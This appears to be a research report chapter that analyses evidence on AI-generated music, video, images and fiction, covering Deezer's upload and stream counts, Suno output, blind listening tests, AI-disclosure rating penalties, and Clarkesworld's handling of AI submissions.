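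This fits the theory that when attempts become easier, the total number of remarkable works rises but their share of all works falls. At first, a small group of adopters made most of the gains. The gains spread after the free generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. The top 10 percent of adopters made nearly 35 percent of the most unusual works before image generators appeared, and about 23 percent by the end of 2023. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top 10 percent's share stayed above 30 percent. The tools seem to have let more people make highly unusual works, though a picture with a new subject may still not appeal to anyone.

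## Platform counts: AI-made music and video

The best-known evidence of a content glut in music comes from Deezer, a streaming service in Paris. Since January 2025, Deezer has run AI detection software on the tracks that labels and distributors send it. Every few months it announces how many were entirely AI-generated.

| When | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all new tracks | Other new tracks per day |
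|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | – | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | about 90,000 |

Most of these numbers come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The earliest percentage and the April 2025 count come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, the November percentage from Deezer (2025), and the last row from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The right-hand column is calculated from the two columns before it.

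The headline about passing 50 percent applies only to the busiest days in June, so AI tracks were probably a little under half on an average day. The count had risen ninefold in 17 months but then seems to have levelled off. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release from October, still put it at nearly 90,000.

The number of AI tracks has almost doubled since November 2025, while the number of other tracks has barely changed. So far, AI music has added to the other tracks rather than replacing them, much as established authors kept publishing while AI books multiplied on Amazon. The other tracks include AI-assisted songs and any AI songs the software missed, so the column doesn't measure how many musicians still work without AI.

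### What Deezer's software counts

Music generators leave faint traces in the sound that people usually can't hear, and Deezer's software looks for them. Deezer says the software misses about two in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 made by people. These errors hardly affect the totals, because the software would wrongly flag at most about nine of the human-made tracks that arrive each day.

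Those are Deezer's own test results, and they presumably cover generators it already knows. Deezer can add a generator to its detection software once it has examples of the output, and says the software is getting better at recognizing unfamiliar generators. Tracks from a new generator could still go undetected for a while, which would make the published counts too low.

The software analyzes only the sound. Telisha Jones wrote the lyrics to her Xania Monet songs, but Suno generated the voice and the music, so Deezer would presumably count them as fully AI-generated. The 90,000 therefore include songs with lyrics written by a person as well as songs made from a one-line prompt.

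Deezer has reasons to publicize a high count of AI music. It has sold its detection software to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses the software to find AI tracks on its charts. Deezer also presents itself as the service that protects musicians. Outsiders can see which albums Deezer labels as AI, but only Deezer can count everything uploaded to it. Apple Music and Spotify rely on record labels and distributors to declare AI use, so they have no similar count to compare with Deezer's.

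Deezer's published totals are also higher than its daily figures imply. The daily figures for 2025 add up to about 10 million AI tracks, but Deezer says it detected 13.4 million that year. Wendel gives a total of 42 million by August 2026, while the daily figures add up to about 29 million. Deezer may also have found older AI tracks by scanning music it already had, which would explain the gap even if the daily figures are right. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) describes the 13.4 million as roughly 1 percent of the 120 million songs on the service, but it is 11 percent.

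Another streaming service removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, according to the law firm Venable (2026). That is about 205,000 a day, more than the total number of tracks Deezer receives each day. The comparison is rough, because the 75 million includes spam of every kind and may include old tracks, but it makes the figure of 90,000 AI tracks a day more plausible.

### Why a low share of listening does not measure taste

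Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of all streams on Deezer. In 2025, the company judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent, meaning that someone faked the plays, usually with automated accounts. If AI tracks account for 2 percent of streams and 85 percent of those are fake, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.3 percent of all streams.

Deezer keeps tracks flagged as AI-made out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and says this is why their share of listening is so low. People who play these songs on Deezer have mostly had to search for them or follow a link, so the low share doesn't show that listeners have heard AI music and turned it down.

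Deezer took AI tracks out of its playlists partly as a test. Deezer's Manuel Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that the company had wondered whether AI music was a new genre or a taste among younger listeners. It removed the tracks to see how many people would play them unprompted, and found that about 70 percent of the streams were fraudulent. This is a fair test of demand for songs people already know about, but an unknown newcomer's song has almost no such demand, whether or not AI made it.

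Comparing AI music's share of uploads, about half, with its 1 to 3 percent share of streams also exaggerates its failure. The upload figure counts one day's new songs, while streams cover the platform's whole catalog. Most new songs by unknown artists get very few plays. It would be fairer to compare AI tracks with other tracks uploaded in the same month by artists with no following, and Deezer has the data to do this.

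AI tracks' share of streams on Deezer has also grown. In September 2025 it was about 0.5 percent, and up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, so genuine listening was around 0.15 percent of all streams. By January 2026 the share was 1 to 3 percent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Since 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, genuine listening was between 0.15 and 0.45 percent. Genuine listening had therefore stayed the same or grown to as much as three times its earlier share, while Deezer was refusing to recommend the songs.

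People who switch to Deezer from other services bring playlists that they built without Deezer's exclusion of AI-generated tracks. Deezer reported that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Because one track is enough to be counted, this share can be high even if AI-generated songs are rare. If everyone brought 500 songs and one song in 590 was AI-generated, spread at random, about 57 percent of people would have at least one.

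False alarms matter more here than in the upload counts. With 500 songs per person and one wrong flag per 10,000 songs, about 5 percent of people would have at least one human-made song that the software mistook for AI. The share of all songs in these playlists that are AI-generated would be a much better measure of listening than the share of people with at least one.

### Fraud operations and hobbyists

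Streaming services pay royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can upload songs and set automated accounts to play them. At four dollars per thousand streams, a million fake plays earn $4,000. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 100 plays each of 10,000 songs might not, and generative AI makes it cheap to produce that many. Venable describes a musician in North Carolina who pleaded guilty in 2026 to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

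Deezer concludes from the 85 percent figure that the primary purpose of uploading fully AI-generated tracks is fraud. The figure shows that most plays of these tracks were fake, but not that most of the tracks or their uploaders were involved in fraud. Most hobbyists' songs get no plays, so they don't affect the percentage.

Either fraudsters or amateurs could account for most of the uploads. Ninety thousand tracks a day is 2.7 million a month. If 250 fraud operations uploaded 10,000 songs each in a month and 100,000 hobbyists uploaded two each, fraudsters would be responsible for 93 percent of the tracks, even though hobbyists would make up more than 99 percent of the uploaders. But 2.7 million is only 1.35 songs a month for each of Suno's 2 million paying subscribers, so honest amateurs could have produced nearly all of them.

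Moussallam, who has seen the material, calls much of it essentially spam. To show how much of it is spam, Deezer would have to publish how many accounts the tracks come from, or how many tracks had any fake plays.

Suno's download caps may help to separate hobbyists from bulk producers. A hobbyist who releases two songs a month will not notice them. An operation that wants 10,000 songs a month would need 167 subscriptions to the $30 plan, costing about $5,000, unless it bought extra downloads or used another generator. Deezer's October announcement probably came too early to show any effect, because the caps started on September 3 and its totals run only to August. Believe, a company that distributes music to streaming services, had already blocked songs made with Suno in April 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), but Deezer's count still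 rose from 75,000 to 90,000 by June. Believe has since reversed the ban and become a partner of Suno.

Most streaming fraud doesn't use AI songs. Deezer judged 8 percent of all streams in 2025 fraudulent. If AI tracks received 1 to 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, they accounted for between a tenth and a third of the fraud, and automated accounts playing other tracks accounted for the rest.

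Deezer does not pay royalties on streams that it judges fraudulent, so AI tracks dilute other musicians' income only through genuine plays. Those plays make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of streams, or less than 50 cents in every $100 of royalties. Deezer's announcements also cite a forecast by CISAC, an international body of authors' rights societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in that study, but the loss on its own service has so far been much smaller. Losses on the forecast scale could still occur on services that recommend AI tracks, or among businesses that generate background music instead of licensing it.

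### Seven million songs a day

Suno's own numbers are far larger than Deezer's. Suno users generate 7 million songs a day, according to a presentation that Suno showed to investors in the fall of 2025 and that Billboard obtained. *Suno's AI Music Uploads Surpass Spotify's Entire Catalog Every Two Weeks* notes that at this rate they would match Spotify's 100 million tracks in about 14 days. The word "uploads" in that title is wrong, because the 7 million are songs that users generated, whether or not anyone else could hear them.

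Later reports repeat the number. Forbes' *Inside Suno's $2.5 Billion Bet That AI-Made Music Is Here To Stay* (2026) gave over 7 million in April, and Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, gave 7 million in July. Lazarus also reports investor Amy Wu Martin's claim that Suno has grown fourfold since her firm invested in fall 2025. If output grew at a similar rate, the true figure is now much higher.

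Suno's user figure comes from the company itself. Shulman (2025), in *The Future of Music is Already Here*, wrote in November 2025 that nearly 100 million people had made music on Suno, many for the first time. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*, he raised this to more than 100 million in February 2026, including 2 million paying users. Axios gave the same total in September.

The total of 100 million counts everyone who has ever tried Suno, including people who made one song and never came back. Two people briefed on the investor presentation said that most users stop within a month. Shulman also does not say how many of the 100 million were new to making music, which is the number needed to show that Suno has widened access. Still, if only a tenth were, 10 million people would have made their first song.

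Deezer receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, equal to 1.3 percent of the 7 million songs a day that people make on Suno. In November 2025, when current figures were available for both companies, the proportion was 0.7 percent. So roughly one AI-generated track reaches Deezer for every 100 songs made on Suno. The proportion of Suno songs that reach Deezer is lower, because Deezer also counts tracks from Udio and other generators.

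The comparison is rough because Deezer is a single service and the two numbers come from different dates. A song that never reaches Deezer may be on YouTube or TikTok, or in Suno's public listings. But even if ten times as many songs were public elsewhere as on Deezer, nearly nine out of ten would still be private.

Two features of Suno explain why many songs made on it are never published. Each request produces two versions, so a user who publishes only the better one leaves half the songs unpublished. New songs are also private by default, and in a July 2026 publishing guide, Suno complained that many creators leave their best tracks in a private library that "no one will ever hear".

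Shulman, too, says that most Suno songs are personal. MusicRadar's *We have a clear set of principles* interprets this as an attempt to distance Suno from the slop on streaming services. Suno has an interest in saying so, but the comparison with Deezer's count suggests that Shulman is right.

Listening on Suno itself was also low. People briefed on the investor presentation said users streamed about 20 million minutes a day. That averages under three minutes for each of the 7 million new songs, less than one full play of a typical song. Most songs on Suno have probably had only one listener.

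Songs that stay private don't add to the content glut, since nobody has to search past them, but they can still take listening time away from musicians. C.C. Gong, who works at the same investment firm as Wu Martin, said she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations. An investor's habits are poor evidence about the public, but if many people did the same, musicians would lose plays, and Deezer's figures couldn't show that AI was the cause.

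Only a small share of AI-made tracks reaches streaming services, but about 1 percent of Suno's daily output equals the number of all other tracks Deezer receives in a day. If that share doubled, AI tracks would outnumber the others two to one.

### What people make with Suno and Udio

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila et al., 2025) examines what the songs are about and how much of them the users wrote, which counts don't show. It covers 101,953 songs that users published between May and October 2024, about four fifths of them on Suno and the rest on Udio. The data for each song include the input text, such as the lyrics, the prompt and the style tags.

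To find common subjects, the researchers turned 42,163 sets of English lyrics into embeddings and used software to group similar ones. The software found 190 groups but left 61 percent of the lyrics ungrouped, although the researchers saw that many of these resembled the groups. Love was the most common theme. The largest single group was 854 songs of worship, mostly Christian or Muslim. Other groups were about birthdays, mothers, dogs, coffee, Mondays, washing the dishes and the 2024 American election. Songs about AI were split roughly equally between praise and criticism.

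These subjects match the uses that Suno likes to describe. In *The Next Chapter for Suno*, Shulman (2026) mentions birthday songs, group chats turned into music, and hospice patients leaving songs for their families. Shulman chose his examples, but the researchers also found many songs for family members and celebrations in a collection they had not hand-picked. Fraudsters have little reason to publish on Suno or Udio, so the collection provides no information about them.

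Some users put in very little effort. One group of lyrics consists of chatbot refusals, such as "I'm sorry but I can't create that for you", which a user turned into a song and published. Other prompts came from a script that left a placeholder in the text. Many songs were repeated attempts at the same prompt, and one user made most of the songs in a dense group with the same lyrics about love being electric. Even counts of published songs therefore overstate the number of people making them.

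Other users wanted more control than the tools allowed. They put instructions in square brackets among the lyrics, mostly to mark verses and choruses, but some specified chord progressions, exact durations or changes of tempo. The software tended to ignore long strings of instructions, and sometimes sang them. The prompts for about 5 percent of Udio users' songs named a real artist, most often the rapper XXXTentacion, and Udio replaced the name with general descriptions of style. The tools of 2024 gave these users only some of the control that Ted Chiang says prompting lacks.

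Only a quarter of the published Suno songs had a record of a user asking the software to write lyrics from a description. Some of the others were instrumentals, but for most, someone had presumably entered lyrics directly. The data don't show whether users wrote those lyrics themselves or copied them from a source such as a chatbot or an old poem. Forbes reports that most people who pay for Suno start from their own lyrics or voice recordings. If that is right, Jones's way of working is common among paying users.

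English accounted for 47 percent of lyrics on Suno, followed by German and Russian, and 71 percent on Udio. Casini and colleagues note that this mix does not match the world's most spoken languages, perhaps because of where the companies advertised or who has good internet access. Suno's investor presentation describes its most common users as men aged 25 to 34, who spend an average of 20 minutes on each song. Neither source records whether users could already play an instrument. The collection also covers only six months of output from much older models, and it includes only published songs, which are probably better than the private ones.

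### AI video on YouTube

Nobody outside YouTube can count its AI videos the way Deezer counts its AI tracks. Researchers and journalists see only what any viewer can, so they have picked groups of channels or videos and judged whether AI made them.

In August 2025, the Guardian found that nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing YouTube channels posted only AI-generated content, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. This count leaves out channels that mix generated and filmed footage, but it would include a channel like Neural Viz, whose maker writes every script and acts every part. It also covers only the fastest-growing channels, which are a tiny part of the site and may not keep their viewers.

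Later that year, Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, looked at 15,000 of the most popular channels worldwide and found that 278, just under 2 percent, posted nothing but AI slop. Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* reports that these channels together had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and earned an estimated $117 million a year. The ten highest earners made an estimated $33.6 million, led by an Indian channel about an animated monkey.

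Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts, or brief vertical videos, in its feed. It classed 104 of them, or 21 percent, as AI-made. It called a third "brainrot", meaning low-quality videos made to earn money by holding attention. That category includes AI slop, so the two groups overlap.

The test is too small to show what YouTube viewers in general see. It followed one account, and the result depended on where Kapwing stopped, because the first 16 videos contained none of this material and the proportion then began to climb. Kapwing concedes that only Google, which owns YouTube, could say whether its recommendations favor such videos or people upload a great many of them. The Decoder calls the 104 videos AI-generated, while Ammon News calls them AI slop, a term that also judges their quality. People tend to notice AI video when it looks wrong, so counts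 made by eye probably miss the most convincing examples.

Deezer and YouTube treat AI-made work in nearly opposite ways. Deezer recommends none of the AI tracks it detects. They get 1 to 3 percent of its streams, and most of those streams are fake. YouTube's feed showed unrequested AI videos to a new user, and AI-only channels have collected billions of views. Much of the difference in audience must come from curation, though watching a short video also takes less effort than listening to a song. Neither service's figures show what people would choose if they could easily find both AI-made and human-made work and knew which was which.

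A more recent count shows that a few people may be behind a large number of views. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) traced more than two dozen channels to one coordinated network that published AI-made news about Russia's war in Ukraine, using synthetic presenters, scripts written by language models and invented headlines. One video, from January 2026, falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, looked for signs of coordination as well as signs of AI, so its count does not depend only on how the videos look. In a list of AI channels, this network would appear as more than two dozen separate creators.

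## Surveys and blind tests: what audiences want and can tell

Platform figures can't show what people would choose if they knew how each work was made. Researchers have studied this by surveying people, and by testing whether they can hear that a work was made with AI and how a label changes their opinion.

### Three songs and a 97 percent failure rate

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos, on behalf of Deezer, played three songs, two of them fully AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which were fully AI-generated. Wendel reported that 97 percent of people failed the test, 71 percent were surprised by the result, and 52 percent felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell.

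In Ipsos's listening test, people passed only if they identified all three samples correctly (O'Brien, *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*), so the 97 percent who failed include everyone who got two right. All three samples were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy (TechCentral.ie, *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music*, 2025).

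Someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of participants did, which suggests that at least one song misled them. If the songs were equally hard and people judged each one independently, they got each right about 31 percent of the time. The pass rate would also be 3 percent if people were right half the time on two songs and 12 percent of the time on a third, very misleading one. "Don't know" answers, if Ipsos allowed them, would lower the pass rate too. Deezer could clear this up by publishing the results for each song.

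O'Brien, a journalist at The Verge, played the same songs to ten people. One person identified all three correctly, and 43 percent of the group's individual answers were correct. Several said one song was so obviously AI-made that it had to be a trap, so they called it real. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but their second-guessing shows that a test can cause errors that ordinary listening would not.

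The Ipsos result is good evidence that AI-made rock can fool most people for the length of a sample. It is weak evidence about other genres, full songs or singers people already know. The test also used only three songs, too few to tell how much the result depended on the listeners' skill and how much on the choice of songs.

### Blind tests with more works

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners could pick out the AI-made song in a pair. One was a Suno song shared on Reddit, and the other was a human-made song from a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. The final sample of 308 people excluded anyone who did not recognize Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a check question or who already knew one of the other songs.

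Listeners who heard two randomly paired songs and picked one as AI-made were right 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66 percent of the time, and 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. Presumably a metal track and a pop song differ in so many ways that listeners don't notice a slightly odd voice. But 43 percent of all answers were "both", "neither" or "can't say", which were always wrong, so only about a third of all answers were correct. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who knew about AI music tools. People don't hear songs in matched pairs on a streaming service, so most listeners there probably do no better than those who heard random pairs.

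People did slightly better with pictures. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and more than 11,000 people guessed which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers and found that the typical person got 60 percent right. The test was harder than everyday browsing because the blog's author had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands.

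Participants also named a favorite picture, which they judged to be human-made 77 percent of the time. Other participants judged the same pictures human-made only 55 percent of the time. The gap was equally large for AI-made and human-made favorites. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made favorite, and four in five of those believed a person had made it. Their dislike may be sincere but based on a biased sample, since the AI pictures they recognize as AI are mostly the ones they like least.

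Either people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two, but they found the same link in an earlier poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human wrote a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports a similar result for music. Of the listeners who preferred an AI-made calm piece to a human one without knowing which was which, 94 percent thought the AI piece was the human one.

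### The same work with and without a label

Blind tests don't measure whether people would like a work less if they knew AI had made it. To find out, researchers show the same work to different groups and change only what they tell each group about who made it.

Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, using stories and other creative writing by ChatGPT. Readers who learned that AI was involved rated the writing 6.2 percent lower on average, according to Michigan Ross's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty. The penalty also applied to writing that a person had produced with AI help, according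 to their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*.

A newer and much smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave each of 254 Americans one of two 200-word stories, both written by the AI model Claude. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 when a human author's name appeared above them, 4.52 when Claude's did and 4.37 when no author was named. The gap between the first two is about 4 percent, close to what Berg's team found, but 254 people are too few to distinguish a gap that small from chance. The AI label also can't explain why the stories with no named author scored lowest. The researchers excluded 43 of their original 300 participants who could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be, so a line of text above a story is easy to miss.

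Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played 178 people instrumental tracks from two AI generators, Suno and Stable Audio. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that some tracks were human and some AI, and asked them to guess which were which. On a five-point scale, the soundtrack group rated the tracks 3.18, the AI group 2.88 and the guessing group 2.87.

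The word "soundtrack" may have raised ratings by itself. When the researchers adjusted for differences between listeners, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.071). They attribute most of the original effect to people's general attitudes to AI. But they had assigned people to groups at random, and two thirds of the gap remained after the adjustment, so a modest label effect is still plausible. The choice of generator mattered more, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's, about twice the original gap between labels.

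The guessing group is most like today's streaming listeners, who know that some songs are AI-made but not which ones. This group rated the music as low as people who thought all of it was AI-made. If that holds outside the laboratory, suspicion alone may hurt musicians, including those who have never used AI.

### Why a label can lower ratings

People may mark a work down because they think it took little effort. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers guessed that a story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written, and six minutes when the same story was labeled as Claude's. Under every label, readers who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more. People who like a story may assume that someone worked hard on it, so this doesn't prove that perceived effort causes enjoyment.

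Berg's team found that the penalty in their experiments arose because readers saw AI writing as less authentic. Ethics may matter too. One participant in Stammer and colleagues' study wrote of AI music, "I think it undermines and abuses artists", an objection that does not depend on how good the music is.

People can also use an AI label as a clue to a work's likely quality. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books on Amazon got fewer and lower ratings than other books, so a shopper who knows nothing else about a book has some reason to pass over one with an AI label. This explains shopping choices better than ratings in experiments, where people have already read the story or heard the song.

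The penalty also differs by genre. Stammer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an AI label made people like classical excerpts less but had no such effect on electronic music, which already sounded artificial to listeners. A newcomer making dance tracks may therefore lose less by disclosing AI use than one making gospel songs.

### What listeners tell pollsters

Ipsos repeated its survey for Deezer in 2026, again with 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Wendel published the results on November 17.

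| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated music should have a clear label | 80% | 80% |
| AI will lead to more generic, low-quality music on streaming services | 51% | 54% |
| AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music | 64% | 67% |
| Fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |
| Would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, out of curiosity (streaming users) | 66% | 61% |
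| Would like to filter out fully AI-generated music (streaming users) | 45% | 41% |

The share of people who use AI at least weekly rose by 13 points between 2025 and 2026, to 49 percent, but attitudes toward AI music did not become more favorable. In the United States, the share who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37 percent, compared with 61 percent in Brazil. Many people also distinguish between uses. Across all countries, 45 percent would accept a favorite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, and 54 percent would not accept a full track made with little human involvement.

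Deezer paid for both surveys and sells AI detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the answers. It also plans to launch a switch in December that hides fully AI-generated music from search results. Ipsos set quotas to match each country's population, so any slant is more likely to come from the questions. Asking whether AI music should have a label, without mentioning any drawback, encourages people to say yes. However, demand for a filter did not grow, a result that does not serve Deezer's interest. The research company Luminate, which does not run a streaming service, also found that opinion was getting worse. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that net interest in AI music, the share of people interested minus the share not interested, fell from −13 to −20 percent between May and November 2025.

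In the 2026 survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with its new subscribers in October, 57 percent of whom had at least one such track. The comparison makes it likely that many listeners are mistaken, but it doesn't show how many, because the two figures describe different people. If they described the same people, only 43 percent would have AI-free playlists, so at least 31 percent would be wrong about their own. People who switch to Deezer may have longer playlists than most, or may have chosen it because they dislike AI music.

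According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026), the 80 percent who want labels also want them on AI-assisted songs, but Deezer's new filter will not cover those songs because, its chief executive says, they are harder to detect. Labels on AI-assisted songs therefore depend on makers disclosing that they used AI.

### How readers voice suspicion

When books carry no label, some readers accuse writers of using AI. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked a sample by hand.

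Only 38 of the reviews, or 4.4 percent, raised the suspicion. The rate was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI, where all 13 accusations were about three titles. Gardening came second, at 5.7 percent. Some reviewers of gardening books had concrete evidence, such as AI-made pictures or an author who did not seem to exist.

Other accusations were weaker. Seven of the 36 that Dibia could classify came with no reason, and two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. "AI-generated" has become a way of calling a book formulaic. Reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow also blamed AI 13 percent of the time if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4 percent if it was about gardening, history or self-help.

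Self-published books drew more suspicion than books from established publishers. Some of that suspicion may be justified, since detection software finds a lot of AI text in books by new authors. But it also puts a self-published beginner who writes without AI at greater risk of a false accusation than an author with an established publisher.

The accusations did not seem to hurt the bestsellers. Accused books ranked about as high as the others, and the most accused title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, still had 4.1 stars. This comparison leaves out any books that suspicion kept off the bestseller lists. The low rate of accusations is also not evidence that AI text is rare, since undisclosed AI novels have sold well on Amazon.

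### What video makers say

Creators are more positive than audiences, at least in *AI & Creators*, a survey that the research company Radius carried out for YouTube. In it, 92 percent of creators said they already used generative AI tools. Saving time was among the top three reasons for 29 percent, and making better content for 26 percent. Of the creators surveyed, 89 percent expected the tools to narrow the gap with big studios by giving independent creators better access to special effects and production design.

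YouTube has an interest in these answers, because it wants creators to use AI and presents the survey as guidance for policymakers. Its summary doesn't say how many people Radius asked or how it chose them. The 92 percent could include someone who once asked a chatbot for a video title, and the 89 percent is a prediction. The survey covers people who were already creators, so it can't show whether AI brought anyone new to video. Even in this group, 74 percent wanted guidelines for posting AI-made content responsibly.

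### What honesty costs a newcomer

Suppose two beginners release equally good songs made with the same AI tool, and only one of them says so. Listeners mostly can't hear how either song was made, so they treat the undisclosed song as human work and rate the other lower for using AI.

The penalty is probably larger than the rating experiments suggest, because those experiments begin after people have agreed to read or listen. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music. If a new song needs 20 listeners for its play count to be meaningful, a beginner who labels the song as AI-generated would have to reach about 33 people. Unlike an established singer, a beginner has no fans who will listen anyway.

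Many makers apparently know this. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* mentions romance novelists who use AI tools without telling their readers. Labels may also change the work itself. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes experiments with people making pictures, and proposes that creators who expect a label use the tool differently because they worry that audiences will overlook their contribution.

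Detection software removes the advantage of lying about fully AI-generated sound, since Deezer labels the track whatever the uploader says. But a lyricist like Telisha Jones would presumably get the same label. The software often misses AI-assisted work, so its makers lose out only if they disclose that they used AI.

Labels can help honest makers find a sympathetic audience. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people who felt positive about AI were much more willing to recommend the stories labeled as Claude's. A more detailed label, naming the person who wrote the words and the software that generated the vocals, might also reduce the penalty. Researchers writing for FIU News think that audiences care how much of the work AI did, but they told their own participants only that AI was used. Berg found that presenting AI writing as a collaboration did not reliably help, though a vague mention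 of collaboration gives readers much less information than a list of who did what.

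## Records of selection: editors, festivals and platform rules

An editor who promises to consider every submission has to look at all of them, while readers and listeners can ignore most of what is available. Some editors have counted their submissions, and the most useful records come from *Clarkesworld*, an online science fiction and fantasy magazine that Neil Clarke started in 2006. It pays for stories and accepts submissions from anyone, including unpublished writers.

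### The closure of February 2023

Neil Clarke, editor of the magazine *Clarkesworld*, had dealt with plagiarists for years. A few people would copy an old story, disguise the wording with software, and submit it for the fee. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Clarke (2023) reported in *A Concerning Trend* that by mid-February, 38 percent of that month's submissions had ended in a ban. On February 20, more than 50 stories arrived before noon, and he closed the magazine to submissions.

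When *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in February 2023, it had received 700 stories written by people and 500 written by machines that month, its editor, Neil Clarke, told NPR (WKMS, *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories*, 2023). The magazine normally received about 1,100 a month, according to Chicago Review of Books (2024).

Clarke told NPR that he was never in danger of publishing one of the machine-written stories, because they were much worse than most of what people had sent him in 17 years. The senders mostly wanted quick money. Promoters of online side jobs were telling their followers to generate stories with ChatGPT and giving them lists of magazines to try. Magazines that paid well and never closed to submissions received the most of these stories. The senders were not the sort of people supporters of the tools have in mind, so the episode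 is better evidence of what bulk producers do than of what beginners can write.

The closure still hurt beginners, since it shut out everyone. Clarke also worried that other editors might invite stories only from authors they knew or refuse submissions from countries that sent a lot of spam. Either would keep out new and international writers.

### How the magazine sorts stories now

*Clarkesworld* reopened the following month. In 2025 it received 14,805 submissions, or about 1,233 a month, according to Clarke's *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026). That count excludes the AI-generated stories that led to bans, but includes stories he suspects were partly made or translated by AI.

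Clarke wrote software that looks for suspicious patterns, which he keeps secret and has to update regularly. It sends suspicious stories to a queue that only he reads, while the magazine's first readers, known as slush readers, work through the others. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer checks next time. Some wrongly flagged stories were later published, after a delay of a few hours to a couple of weeks. Clarke says the system has coped with surges much worse than the one that closed the magazine to submissions.

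Submissions rose by roughly 130 a month from 2024 to 2025, and suspicious stories account for about all of the growth. Clarke says none of these stories stood a chance of reaching the second round, in which editors read a story several times. He can vouch only for the ones he or his software noticed. An AI-assisted story that passed as human work would have stayed in the main queue, and he would have counted it with the rest.

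The second round had 179 stories, 20 fewer than the year before. Clarke attributes the drop to editors, who are pickier than slush readers, doing more of the first reading. Acceptances rose slightly, so the additional submissions took up time but did not stop the magazine from finding stories.

The first waves of AI submissions came mostly from outside the United States and were wholly generated. The United States is now the largest source, and more of the stories are only partly generated. Some of these writers are presumably sincere beginners, but the guidelines bar any story "translated, written, developed, or assisted" by AI, including one that a person wrote in Portuguese and used AI to translate into English.

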